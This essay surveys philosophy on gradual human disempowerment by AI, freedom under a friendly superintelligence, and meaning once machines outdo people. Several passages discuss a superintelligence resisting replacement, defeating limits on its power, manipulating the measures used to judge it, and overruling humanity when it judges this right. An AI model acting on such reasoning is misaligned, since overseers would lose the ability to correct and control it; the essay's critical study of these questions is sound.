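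*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) compares how often people used certain words in unscripted spoken English before and after 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Most of the words that language models overuse became more common, though the rise was moderate and weaker than the sharp jumps in written English. A jump in writing may only mean that a chatbot did the writing, so a rise in speech is better evidence that people have changed. But it doesn't prove that chatbots caused the change. Some of the words may already have been spreading, and the models may at most have sped them up. People may also say "align" more often because they are discussing how to align AI. And people can adopt a word without changing their values. The shift towards "personal focus" in *Deflecting the Value Compass* is closer to a change in values, but it was temporary.

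Sahoo thinks that losing culture is more dangerous than losing work or political power because people would not notice. People know when they have lost their jobs, but if a culture has changed what they want, they will judge the change by their new wants and find nothing wrong. This is the problem of approval afterwards on the scale of a society. But the claim that people would not notice is partly true by definition, because Sahoo counts a change as memetic capture only if people can no longer recognise it. Actual cultures are seldom uniform enough for everyone to miss a change. Grandparents complain, emigrants come home and are shocked, and religious minorities keep their own schools.

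To detect such changes from outside, Sahoo proposes an index of human influence on culture,

$$I = \sum_k w_k\,\pi_k,$$

where the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The four scores $\pi_k$ stand for the share of widely consumed works that people made, the share of decisions about distribution that people took, how much people deal with each other instead of with AI, and how diverse the AI's output is. An average can hide a collapse. With equal weights, the share of human-made works could fall from 0.9 to 0.3 without changing the index, provided that the score for diversity rose from 0.4 to 1. Sahoo would therefore have regulators step in when any one score falls sharply. Even then, the index would count who made a film and not whether its values were ones that people would want to keep.

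### Ownership, votes and AI representatives

If people can't earn influence by working, perhaps they can keep it by owning capital. Kulveit and his co-authors doubt this, and cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. But an aristocrat who had sold half his fields and bought shares in every railway and cotton mill would have done much better. If every citizen held shares in all the AI companies, people's incomes could grow as fast as the economy.

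Most people own very little, however, so someone would first have to give them the shares, and courts and police would then have to protect their ownership. Shares also bring income more reliably than control. A shareholder who can't follow what the company does will probably vote as its AI advises. Ownership could keep people rich for a long time, but their influence would depend on politics.

In politics, people might keep the vote, but it could decide less. Ministers could ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. Strikes would lose their force, and automated police might be able to stop a protest before it began. If the government also paid everyone an income from AI profits, it would have a power over its citizens that it lacks when it depends on their taxes. Kulveit and his co-authors regard this as shifting the burden. The state would support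 people whose work was no longer needed, but they would then depend on it entirely.

Pensioners show that voting can preserve a group's influence after the economy stops needing its labour. They do little paid work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to offend them because they turn out to vote. But pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves, and the officials who count their votes are human too. No society has yet existed in which nobody's work was needed, so we can't tell whether votes would be enough to preserve people's influence in one.

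The most promising answer may be to give people aligned AI representatives, whose goals and conduct match what those people want or value. Kulveit and his co-authors list such representatives among the ideas worth developing, since they could argue for people's interests at the speed of the systems replacing those people. They also insist that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions isn't enough. If every company's AI faithfully maximises that company's profits, the companies will all replace people, whatever their owners would have preferred for the world as a whole.

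This argument is convincing if AI systems follow narrow instructions. It is less convincing if they understand what their users want overall, including a say in the future, and act as their representatives. They could then foresee the outcome, warn people and negotiate an agreement to prevent it, and they might well do this better than human diplomats. Even if they succeeded, people would have influence only to the extent that their representatives would have acted differently had people wanted different things, and a representative that someone consults about everything will also help shape what that person wants.

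### Would people notice and stop it?

People might have little to complain about for some years. In a simple model by Kulveit and his co-authors, wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Meanwhile, the companies that gained from AI would have more to spend on lobbying, and students would avoid careers they expected AI to take.

Humanity may still be able to recover if it notices its loss of influence late. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has lost both its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. Delegating work to AI doesn't meet that definition on its own. Ruth's water board can let an AI system run the reservoir and remain in charge, as long as it can dismiss the system and hire engineers.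 If nobody has trained as an engineer for 30 years, the board's right to dismiss the system is of little use.

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, published the fullest critique of gradual scenarios in August 2026. He objects that they describe how technology affects society but not how society would react. In the versions by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, each development makes the next one worse, and nothing counteracts them. Yet people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers whom AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also doubts that AI would spread evenly, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate it differently.

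People may react before superintelligence arrives. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in social life, caused by the expectation of superintelligence, that is strong enough to redirect or stop AI development. A prediction of disempowerment could therefore defeat itself by alarming people into action. There are already signs of such a reaction. After Alexandr Wang's warning in November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wanted to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, though a demand from one member of Congress is far from becoming law.

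The historical cases give Jedlička's argument limited support. The machine-breakers lost, and he accepts that their direct effect was often short-lived. Hollywood's writers struck in 2023 and won limits on the studios' use of AI, but they won because the studios still needed writers. If resistance depends on that kind of leverage, it has to come before AI can do the workers' jobs.

There seems to be no published reply to Jedlička yet, but Kulveit and his co-authors had anticipated parts of his objection. They warned that if some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect their people's influence, the most powerful economies might be those whose people had lost the most influence. Jedlička does make it look unlikely that people would lose their influence smoothly and without opposition, but he doesn't show that the opposition would win, and he grants that a failed revolt might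 strengthen the existing order for decades.

### "The Silent Consensus"

In November 2026, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, argued that many people in the AI industry have already given up on keeping human influence. His essay appeared in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and OpenAI published the same text as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views are his own. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. Its managers only slow it down, so they give up control. Once this has happened everywhere, people live very comfortably but no longer decide where things go. The silent consensus is that this handover is inevitable, or at least that nobody can describe a convincing alternative, and that the best people can hope for is that the machines will be kind. Ball rejects this view, but he also rejects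 the common reassurance that AI is a mere tool without real understanding.

This consensus is hard to verify, especially as Ball treats people's silence about it as a sign that it exists. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* relays an Axios report that some employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, think people will and should hand authority over to AI safely. Anthropic disputes this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". *Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces his statement. Mowshowitz confirms that it matches Amodei's other public statements, but thinks no AI company has a workable plan for avoiding a handover. He thinks every alternative he knows of is at least as bad as a handover, except not building superintelligence.

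Amodei also distinguishes an AI that runs the world from one that drives a car or designs a cancer drug. That distinction makes sense for any single task, but Kulveit and his co-authors worry about what happens when people hand over thousands of such tasks, each for a good reason. Ruling out handing government to AI doesn't address their concern. Amodei does accept that society may need to slow or stop some uses of AI, for instance where they would destroy jobs too quickly.

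Ball considers the objection that people can't lose control of the world because no collective "we" controls it now. He agrees that nobody steers the world from above, but answers that humans collectively are still its main actors and that no other species seriously competes with them for resources. The argument about dependence helps explain how both can be true, since millions of customers, workers and voters who have never met can keep institutions roughly responsive to people without anyone being in charge. The objection is right about individuals, though, because most people have never had much influence on history to lose.

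Ball argues that humans should keep their primacy because they built civilisation, discovered morality and law, and have lives that can go well or badly. Their standing in that civilisation doesn't depend on being the most intelligent, he says, just as he doesn't lose his standing as a citizen because his neighbour has better judgment. Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical report of the lecture behind the essay, agrees with his conclusion but finds his alternative unattractive because it would restrict knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry.

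The example of the neighbour shows that better judgment gives nobody a right to rule. The appeal to history is weaker. A newborn has full standing despite having built nothing, and if past achievements conferred standing, machines could earn it by proving theorems. Ball himself grants that machines are in some sense heirs to the human record. His argument also concerns what people are entitled to, while Kulveit and his co-authors ask what would make anyone respect that entitlement. A clever neighbour still needs other people's business, their votes and sometimes their help. Colonial governments in North America generally treated Indigenous nations with less respect once they no longer needed them as allies and trading partners, although the treaties were still in force.

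## Would people be free under a superintelligence that meant them well?

A superintelligence that cared about people could respect their rights even if it needed nothing from them. If it could overrule Ruth's town at any moment but never did, she would be free from actual interference. Sparrow would still call her unfree, based on Pettit's account of freedom.

That account goes back to ancient Rome. A Roman slave with a kind master might do as he liked all day, but only with his master's permission, and the Romans did not call him free. Pettit compares such a person to a horse whose rider lets it go where it pleases while keeping hold of the reins. In his view, freedom is non-domination, and one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

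The first condition is about what the powerful party could do, whether or not it ever acts. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government. When he lets her say what she likes at election time, she has latitude but still depends on his will.

Pettit uses "arbitrary" to mean roughly "unchecked", rather than random or unfair. In his early work, power was arbitrary if its holder could use it as he pleased, without having to consider what the people affected saw as their interests. He later wrote of "uncontrolled" interference. On either account, interference can be arbitrary even when it is kind, and it isn't always arbitrary when it is annoying. If a man gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tells her to return it only 24 hours after he asks, she interferes with him when she makes him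 wait, but on his terms. Taxes can also be non-arbitrary if the citizens who pay them share control of the state.

The choices that matter most to Pettit are the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and running one's own affairs. People are secure enough in these when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. He calls this the eyeball test. Passing it depends on whether people have good reason to be afraid or deferential, whatever they feel. A timid man may therefore be free even if he is afraid of everyone, and a slave doesn't become free by defiantly fearing nobody.

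### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow applies this account to a superintelligence that is friendly to people. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in steps, roughly as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
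4. Even a friendly superintelligence would have that capacity.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

One objection to step 4 is that a friendly superintelligence would interfere only when this was in people's interests. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator does the same and is still a dictator. People are free under such power only if they could resist it when they judged that it didn't serve them.

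Perhaps the superintelligence would just carry out people's wishes. It could ask them what they wanted, listen to their debates and find the best way to bring it about, as Russell has proposed. Sparrow thinks there is something in this, but he says that power must be "hostage to reason", and he stresses both nouns. A government has to justify itself in terms its citizens accept, and if they aren't convinced, they must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If so, it would go on listening to people only for as long as it wanted to. (If people could reliably switch it off, this answer would fail, and so would step 4.)

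The remaining reply is that engineers could build the system so that it never wanted to harm anyone. Sparrow distinguishes a machine that never *will* want to harm people from one that *cannot* want to. The first could still harm them if it wanted, so it dominates them. The second would leave them free, but he doubts that it would be a real agent and that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also warns that if the machine's idea of human interests were fixed, that idea might come to differ from people's own.

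The doubt about agency is weak. Luck points out that most readers could not form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are agents. Pettit accepts that a check inside someone's mind can prevent domination if it makes them unable to interfere with others, as a phobia does. Even by his standard, a superintelligence with something like a phobia of overruling people would not dominate them. The practical difficulties are more serious, since people would have to get the phobia right the first time and be sure that it would last.

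Sparrow suspects that writers on friendly AI overlook domination partly because money from the technology industry funds much of their work. This funding may explain why they are interested in the machine's motives, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about freedom.

### A good God would dominate people too

Luck replaces the superintelligence with God in Sparrow's argument. Luck's version needs only a God who is at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the superintelligence would be, and who could intervene in the world, even if he never does. Sparrow's answers apply equally to such a God. He would act in people's interests, but so does a benevolent dictator. He might consult people, but they could never overthrow him. He could not want to do evil, yet believers don't usually conclude that he isn't an agent. Nobody could look him in the eye as an equal. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's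 argument should apparently hope that there is no God.

Some people hope there is no God, such as the writer Christopher Hitchens, who compared life under God to life in North Korea. But many others, including some who don't believe in God, would be glad if a good God existed, and Luck thinks they must reject one of the argument's steps.

Luck rejects the first. He imagines two futures in which technology has made humanity rich, decadent and frightened of rivals, so it decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comfort. In one future, people have a superintelligence that can't act against their interests, and they end up destroying or dominating all other sentient life. In the other, the superintelligence can act against their interests when that is right, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better, although people in it live under domination. He concludes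 that they should want optimal freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have alongside a power that would interfere only when it was right.

In Luck's view, a well-meaning superintelligence should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding a child a little too harshly, because some harms are too small to justify taking away a person's freedom.

The two futures show that freedom isn't the only thing worth wanting. But "People should want to be free" can mean that freedom is one good among several or that it outweighs all the others. Sparrow's conclusion depends on something close to the second meaning, and Luck gives a good reason to reject that. The first meaning still holds, so people would lose something under a friendly superintelligence, even if the loss were worth it. A follower of Pettit could also choose Luck's second future without giving up anything,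 because humanity does most of the dominating in the first. Both futures concern harm to others, so they don't show that Ruth should want anything to have the power to overrule her about her own work or religion.

Luck finds some support for his view in the way people raise children. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because removing all of it would deprive the children of proper care and closeness. In her view, parents should dominate their children as little as they can, but some domination is justified. This helps Luck show that domination isn't always wrong. He admits that it doesn't show much about adults, since children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and he says he is not arguing that humanity is too immature to govern itself. The comparison with children would give that argument little support, even if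 a superintelligence exceeded an adult by more than an adult exceeds a toddler. Adults let parents overrule toddlers because toddlers can't run their own lives, and adults could still run theirs if a cleverer being existed. Parents' power also normally ends when the child grows up.

### Can't other people already overpower anyone?

*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) argues that if the mere capacity to interfere with someone is enough to dominate them, nobody can be free, because everyone who lives among other people is exposed to that capacity. By that standard, Odysseus was not free among his own crew, who tied him to the mast on his orders but could have thrown him overboard on any day of the voyage.

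He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower the slave together, though none could do it alone. Suppose one master is ready to attack and the other two are kind. The slave is plainly at the mercy of the kind ones, since he is safe only while both stay kind. Now suppose the first master becomes kind too. Two masters would have to turn on the slave before he was in danger, rather than one, but he still depends on their goodwill and still has reason to keep them happy.

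Simpson then gives a real setting for this, in which a young Dalit, a member of the caste that other Indians used to call untouchable, draws water from a well that upper castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker. But if an angry Brahmin looks for help attacking him, he depends on the bystanders to refuse. If everyone in the village has sincerely rejected caste, he draws his water without thinking about danger. Most people would say that he is now free. But only the villagers' consciences have changed, and Pettit holds that a person with unchecked power dominates others even if he is kind or thinks it wrong to interfere. Simpson himself thinks that people's freedom has to rest partly on one another's virtue.

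If he is right, the mere existence of a being that could overpower people would not take away a freedom they had before. Pettit replies that people might form a group able to attack someone even though no existing group is able to do so. A group has the power to interfere only if its members know they have it. A café full of racists dominates a customer if each of them knows the others would back him up if he taunted her. If they all hated her privately and none of them knew about the others, the group would not yet dominate her, though it might soon.

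Simpson also thinks that if citizens can act together against an oppressive government, they can act together against any individual citizen. Pettit replies that the people are more like a team with a few set plans, such as how to vote and how to challenge a law in court. Those plans don't give them a plan for attacking an individual, just as drivers' shared plan for avoiding collisions doesn't give them one for attacking cyclists.

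It is a little odd that this reply makes freedom depend on what potential enemies know about one another, but that is enough to distinguish the villagers from a superintelligence. A single superintelligence doesn't have to find allies or guess whether they will join in. Even a thousand copies of one system might each know what the others would do, so by Pettit's test they could count as a gang without having to organise first. Simpson's objection is therefore a bigger problem for Pettit's theory of politics than for Sparrow's worry.

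### Does very unlikely interference make people less free?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer avoid the problem of coalitions by counting probability. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* explains that, on their view, people's overall freedom depends partly on how likely they are to suffer interference in the future. Suppose each master has a 10% chance of turning cruel in a given year. A slave with one master then has a 10% chance of being treated cruelly that year. If a slave has three masters, and at least two must turn cruel before he suffers, the chance falls to 2.8%, provided that the masters change their minds independently. On their view, a village that has sincerely given up caste would hardly reduce anyone's freedom.

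On this view, a superintelligence would threaten people's freedom only to the extent that its goodwill was unreliable. But even small risks add up over time. If the chance that it would turn on people were one in a thousand each year, the chance that it would do so within a thousand years would be about 63%. If the yearly chance were one in a million, the chance over the same period would be about 0.1%. Carter and Kramer would therefore care a great deal about the machine's motives, while Sparrow regards those motives as a distraction.

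They also explain why even a kindly treated slave seems unfree. He may be able to go to the market or insult his master, but probably not both, because his master would lock him up after the insult. So he has fewer combinations of actions open to him than a free man. Goldwater similarly argues that supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference. But he reports that Carter and Kramer concede that, on their view, the slave's unfreedom depends on how likely his master is to interfere. Pettit finds this inadequate, because he thinks that owning someone makes that person unfree however the owner is likely to behave.

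The two accounts often agree about particular people. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, asks whether they agree because they ultimately describe the same thing or because they describe different things that usually occur together. The accounts would disagree about people living under a reliably kind superintelligence, which would have complete power and almost no chance of misusing it. No human master has ever been like that. Our horror at slavery comes from a world in which masters could be cruel and often were, so it may be a poor guide to whether power alone makes people unfree.

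The eyeball test also becomes hard to apply. Sparrow expects people to pander to the machine, as dogs and cats do to those who feed them, in case it stops treating them well. He thinks they would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. But people would gain nothing from flattery if it couldn't sway the machine, and if they had excellent evidence that the machine would never hurt them, it's unclear what good reason they would have to fear it. They might then pass the test even though the machine met all three conditions for dominating them. Pettit could reply that being under another's power is a concern in itself, which his 2026 paper separates from worry about how likely that power is to be used. But someone who worries only about the likelihood will find nothing in the definition of domination to change their mind.

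Most of that paper is a reply to another philosopher, Niko Kolodny, who thinks that what is wrong with slavery and caste is inferiority. In his sense, a difference in power makes one person another's inferior only if the people involved know about it and either the stronger person uses or welcomes it or the weaker person submits to it. Pettit applies this to Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If Torvald were entirely well disposed towards her and regretted having that power, Nora would not be his inferior by Kolodny's account. But he would still dominate her, and only a change in the law would end that.

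Pettit doesn't discuss AI, but the contrast is useful here. A modest superintelligence that regretted its power could probably avoid making people its inferiors. It might not even count as a superior, since Kolodny thinks that only natural persons can rank above others. But he also counts gratitude to the powerful for holding back as a form of submission, and people might well feel grateful to such a machine. Modesty would not end domination, though. The remedy that works for Nora would also fail, because a superintelligence that could defeat any attempt to limit it could set aside a law as easily as overrule a person.

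### When people can't follow a ruler's reasons

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this is a general problem. Under theories of government, rulers should give reasons their subjects can accept, or subjects should be able to contest decisions. Rost thinks these requirements assume that rulers and subjects have roughly comparable minds. Theorists didn't have to state this assumption because until now it has always been true.

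To test the idea, Rost imagines a superintelligence with one limited job, such as checking whether countries keep their treaties. It honestly tries to do the job. People can suspend or replace it under a constitution, and they have to renew its mandate at intervals. This is much milder than the rule Sparrow fears.

Rost compares a well-meaning superintelligence to a central bank. Elected politicians let the bank set interest rates, but it publishes its minutes, its governor has to answer their questions, and they can eventually appoint someone else. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work, since even a secretive bank can have a governor who is easy to replace. But all three checks rely on politicians and their advisers being able to judge whether the bank is doing well. If they couldn't judge a superintelligence's work, they would learn little from its published reasoning,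 couldn't evaluate its answers, and wouldn't know when to replace it. They might also be unable to replace it if it resisted.

Better tools for looking inside AI systems would help only up to a point. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. A determined reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion, but a superintelligence might be useful precisely because it reasons in ways that no reader could follow. Forcing it to use only arguments that people understand might remove that advantage. The usual republican remedy is to reform the institution, for instance by narrowing its mandate or dismissing its officials. Rost thinks that if the power comes from the gap in ability itself, reformers would have nothing to fix, and philosophers will have to work out what contesting such a ruler could mean.

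Rost considers the objection that a benevolent superintelligence was bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory, and replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards. This shows that the standards can distinguish a central bank from a bad sentencing algorithm, but not that they are right for a different kind of mind. Rost also seems to underrate how far people can check work they couldn't have done. Hardly anyone could have proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map on which neighbouring countries must differ, yet the computer scientist Georges Gonthier used a program called Coq to check a proof step by step. But no such program exists for a pension law, and most of what governments do is more like pension law than mathematics. Several superintelligences might check one another, as Rost suggests, but people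 would then depend on the balance of power between them.

### The case for a kind ruler

Some people would not mind any of this. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said that people would want to be "the family pet", taken care of all the time. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that democracy would survive a superintelligence only if whoever controlled the superintelligence allowed it. A commenter on that essay makes a more careful case than Wozniak's, asking why this should matter if the ruler is benevolent. People limit governments by fixed rules mainly because they can't trust officials to use their judgment well. Every fixed rule gives a bad result in some cases, but people accept this because relying on officials' judgment would be worse. For example, many Americans see nothing good in hate speech but want the law to protect it, for fear of what a government would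 ban next. A wise and kind superintelligence could draw the line in the right place. Rules also let people know in advance what they may do, but people could ask the superintelligence instead and get an answer at once.

The philosopher Joseph Raz gives this view some support. He argues that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by deciding for themselves. A patient usually has good reason to take the dose her doctor prescribes, even if she doesn't understand the pharmacology. If a superintelligence were right about everything, refusing to follow it could look like vanity. Ruth's remaining loss would be that something could happen to her in circumstances that never arise, and it is hard to explain how that makes her life worse.

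One answer is that the superintelligence, like Ball's neighbour, would have no right to rule just because it knew best. The philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that knowing best gives someone that right the expert/boss fallacy. But this answer leaves open whether people would lose anything by gladly following the superintelligence's advice.

A better reply is that many political questions have no correct answer for a wise ruler to know. Suppose a town has the money either to restore its old church or to open a music school, and people who understand all the facts still disagree. If a superintelligence decides, its own preference settles the matter, however kindly it explains itself, whereas the losers of a town vote could at least say that their neighbours outvoted them. The superintelligence could let the town vote, but then it would not be ruling on that question.

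The argument also assumes people would know that their ruler was wise and kind. Raz's account requires them to be able to judge an authority's record, as patients can when they notice that they are getting better. Rost points out that a superintelligence could influence the measures people used to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures were any good. People would then have to rely on the superintelligence to tell them whether they should trust it. This is a strong reason not to hand over power that nobody could take back, though it doesn't make truly benevolent rule bad.

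People can defer to a wiser adviser without giving up the power to refuse. Ruth could take a superintelligence's advice on everything from glue to interest rates and still be free in Pettit's sense, as long as she and her neighbours could stop listening and enforce that decision. On questions with right answers, such as whether a bridge is safe, they would lose very little by deferring. Sparrow worries about people being unable to refuse, though even he allows that in some circumstances they might be right to agree to become an AI's pets. A ruler that cared about their freedom might try to give them back the power to refuse. But if it could reclaim that power whenever it liked, Pettit would say that it still dominated them, and if it could not, it might be unable to stop them from attacking the aliens.

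## Would human effort and achievement still have a point?

Suppose people keep control of the machines and vote to leave them running because they do everything so well. Ruth lives like this in the last version of her story, where she builds cellos that no musician needs. According to the overshadowing argument, she is mostly wasting her time. The argument has five steps:

1. Much of what people do matters because it makes a difference to something that they or others care about.
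2. A superintelligence could do nearly all of it better.
3. If people stopped doing these things, it would do them instead.
4. So human effort would make no difference to how things turn out, or would make them turn out worse.
5. So much of what people do would no longer matter.

Step 3 could fail for a while. If there were too few machines to do everything, they would do what they did best and people would do the rest, just as a busy lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him. But a superintelligence could presumably build more machines.

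Step 5 doesn't follow simply from step 4. A surgeon who removes a burst appendix causes the patient's recovery, even if an equally good colleague could have operated that evening. Most people are already replaceable in this way and don't despair over it, so machines that were merely as good as people wouldn't make human work pointless. Machines that were better would be a bigger problem. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 of the surgeon's patients die, and only 5 would die if a machine operated. If she insists on operating, 15 more patients in every 1,000 will die, and no satisfaction in her work could justify that. Ruth does far less harm if she insists on building cellos, since she only uses up some good spruce.

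### When nobody needs to make an effort

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do if everything went well. He distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, nobody needs to work for a living. Many retired people already live like this, filling their days with things like gardening, swimming, Italian lessons and grandchildren. In deep redundancy, nobody needs to make an effort for any practical purpose at all, so these occupations may lose their point too.

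Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* points out that many activities people believe they value for their own sake turn out to have a large practical component. A retired man may swim to keep his heart healthy, for example, but a pill could do that and also give him the calm he feels afterwards. He may study Italian to read Dante, but a machine could alter his brain so that he woke up knowing it. Bostrom, quoted in The Independent, thinks a superintelligence could even build a perfect substitute for a parent, and that people might then be "slightly harming" their children by raising them themselves.

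The pill is a good test of which component matters to someone. Many people would take it and quit the gym, but fewer would give up a weekly swim with an old friend. So the example shows only that exercise would be pointless for people who do it for their health. Some of the technology Bostrom imagines is also much more speculative than a machine that outperforms people at their jobs. For example, nobody knows whether Italian could be written into a brain without the brain doing most of the usual work of learning it.

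Bostrom lists five things that could still make life worth living:

- pleasure;
- richly textured experience, such as taking in something beautiful or true;
- activities that people do for their own sake;
- artificial purposes, meaning goals that people set themselves or one another in order to have something to strive for;
- sociocultural entanglement, his name for the traditions, relationships and commitments that call on people to do things themselves.

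A reviewer quoted in Hanson's *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* complains that Bostrom surveys the possible answers without choosing one. Other philosophers have chosen an answer, and most of them favor artificial purposes.

### A life of games

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defends games and defines playing one as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could get it there more efficiently by carrying it. She hits it with a club instead, and accepts the rule against carrying because without that rule there would be no golf.

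In Suits's utopia, machines supply every good and can answer every question. One man still builds houses because he enjoys carpentry, and another works on scientific problems without looking up the solutions. Both are playing games by Suits's definition. A superintelligence couldn't spoil these games by being better at them, since the players can exclude it, as marathon runners exclude bicycles. It would make more games possible, because more obstacles would be unnecessary.

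But some work can't continue as a game. A carpenter can still build a house that nobody needs, but a doctor can't make a game of curing a patient when a better treatment is available, because the patient never agreed to be part of one. Suits also doubted whether people could stand his utopia. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the utopia's inhabitants decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living, and start telling themselves that the world needs their houses after all.

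Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) gives a reason to think human achievements would still count even if AI could produce the same things easily. On her account, an achievement is a difficult process by which someone competently brings about a product. It is difficult if it takes intense effort, and competent, roughly, if the person understands what she is doing well enough that her success isn't luck. The product may be worth nothing in itself. A climber who reaches a summit, for example, has produced only her own presence there. The difficulty depends on how much effort the climb takes from her, so it is no less difficult because a helicopter could have taken her to the top. By the same reasoning, making a cello by hand is no less of an achievement if an AI can make one easily.

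But if difficulty were good in itself, people should apparently wash the dishes with weights strapped to their wrists. Bradford can answer that this would add a little worth, but that the effort has better uses. Her account is less convincing about people who were trying to do something useful. Suppose a researcher has worked on a malaria vaccine for 20 years and learns, a week before her trial, that a machine has designed a better one. On Bradford's account, she keeps the value of 20 years of difficult, competent work and loses only whatever a useful product would have added. The researcher would probably say she had lost most of the value, though she would probably also be relieved that a better vaccine exists.

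In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher argues that people should welcome the automation of work. He thinks most jobs are bad for the people who do them and are getting worse. He considers a future in which people merge with machines to stay useful, but he prefers one in which they no longer do necessary work and spend their lives on games and other low-stakes pursuits. He calls this a virtual utopia, though it wouldn't require virtual reality technology, and a chess club would count. The friendships, skills and emotions in it would be real, even though little would depend on who won. How attractive this is depends on what someone would be giving up, so a warehouse worker whose tasks are timed might well prefer it, while a midwife might not.

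### Are chosen obstacles just pretence?

The best-known fictional version of this life is the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels. Superintelligent Minds run its ships and cities, and Banks wrote in *A few notes on The Culture* that the work people do there is "indistinguishable from play, or a hobby". In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), he says that the only desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within is the urge not to feel useless, which it satisfies by doing good works in other civilisations.

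Yudkowsky (2008), in *Amputation of Destiny*, starts from this passage and objects that people in the Culture have become minor characters in their own history, because the Minds make the decisions that matter. He would prefer a future in which people don't have to live alongside beings so far above them. *The Culture novels as a dystopia* applies the complaint to the human agents the Culture sends on dangerous missions abroad. It argues that sending people is an affectation, because the Minds could build artificial agents that would do the job better.

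The charge of pretence is fair against those missions if the agents believe that the Culture needs them, but not against games, because nobody on a football pitch believes that the world needs the ball in the net. Banks gives a good reply in *Look to Windward* (2000), where a composer asks a Mind what the point is of writing a symphony if the Mind could write one just as good. The Mind tells him about climbers who struggle for days up a mountain and find a party at the top who flew there for a picnic. The climbers could also have flown if they had only wanted the view.

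Yudkowsky still has a complaint about scale. A climber in the Culture can do something hard, but she can't end a plague or discover a law of physics, and no game replaces that. We should be careful not to give this loss too much weight, since hardly anyone has ever ended a plague. A superintelligence also couldn't give people back the chance without unacceptable harm. If it withheld a cancer cure so that human researchers could find it, patients would die to protect the researchers' self-respect. Withholding results in pure mathematics would do much less harm, because a delay there rarely kills anyone.

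### Chess and Go

Machines have been better than people at chess since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. For some years afterwards, people could still improve on a computer's play. Two amateurs using three ordinary computers won a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. In top-level correspondence chess, where the rules allow programs, nearly every game is now a draw.

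Chess has thrived where the rules exclude programs. The website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, helped by the pandemic and a television series, and far more people watch Magnus Carlsen than watch programs that would easily beat him. But programs have changed what it takes to win, because top players now memorise long sequences of opening moves that their computers have checked. Carlsen, who gave up his world title for lack of motivation, has promoted a variant that shuffles the starting position, which makes such preparation nearly useless. Chess supports Suits's view, but it has always been a game, so we can't learn much from it about people whose work others used to need.

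Go is less encouraging, at least for Lee Sedol, one of its greatest players. He lost 4–1 to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity he could not defeat. He later said that he had stopped enjoying the game. AlphaGo may not have been his only reason, since he was also 36, past the age at which most Go professionals peak, and had quarrelled with the Korean Go association. Bradford could argue that beating a human champion was as difficult as ever, but that doesn't help someone who wanted to be better at Go than anyone or anything else.

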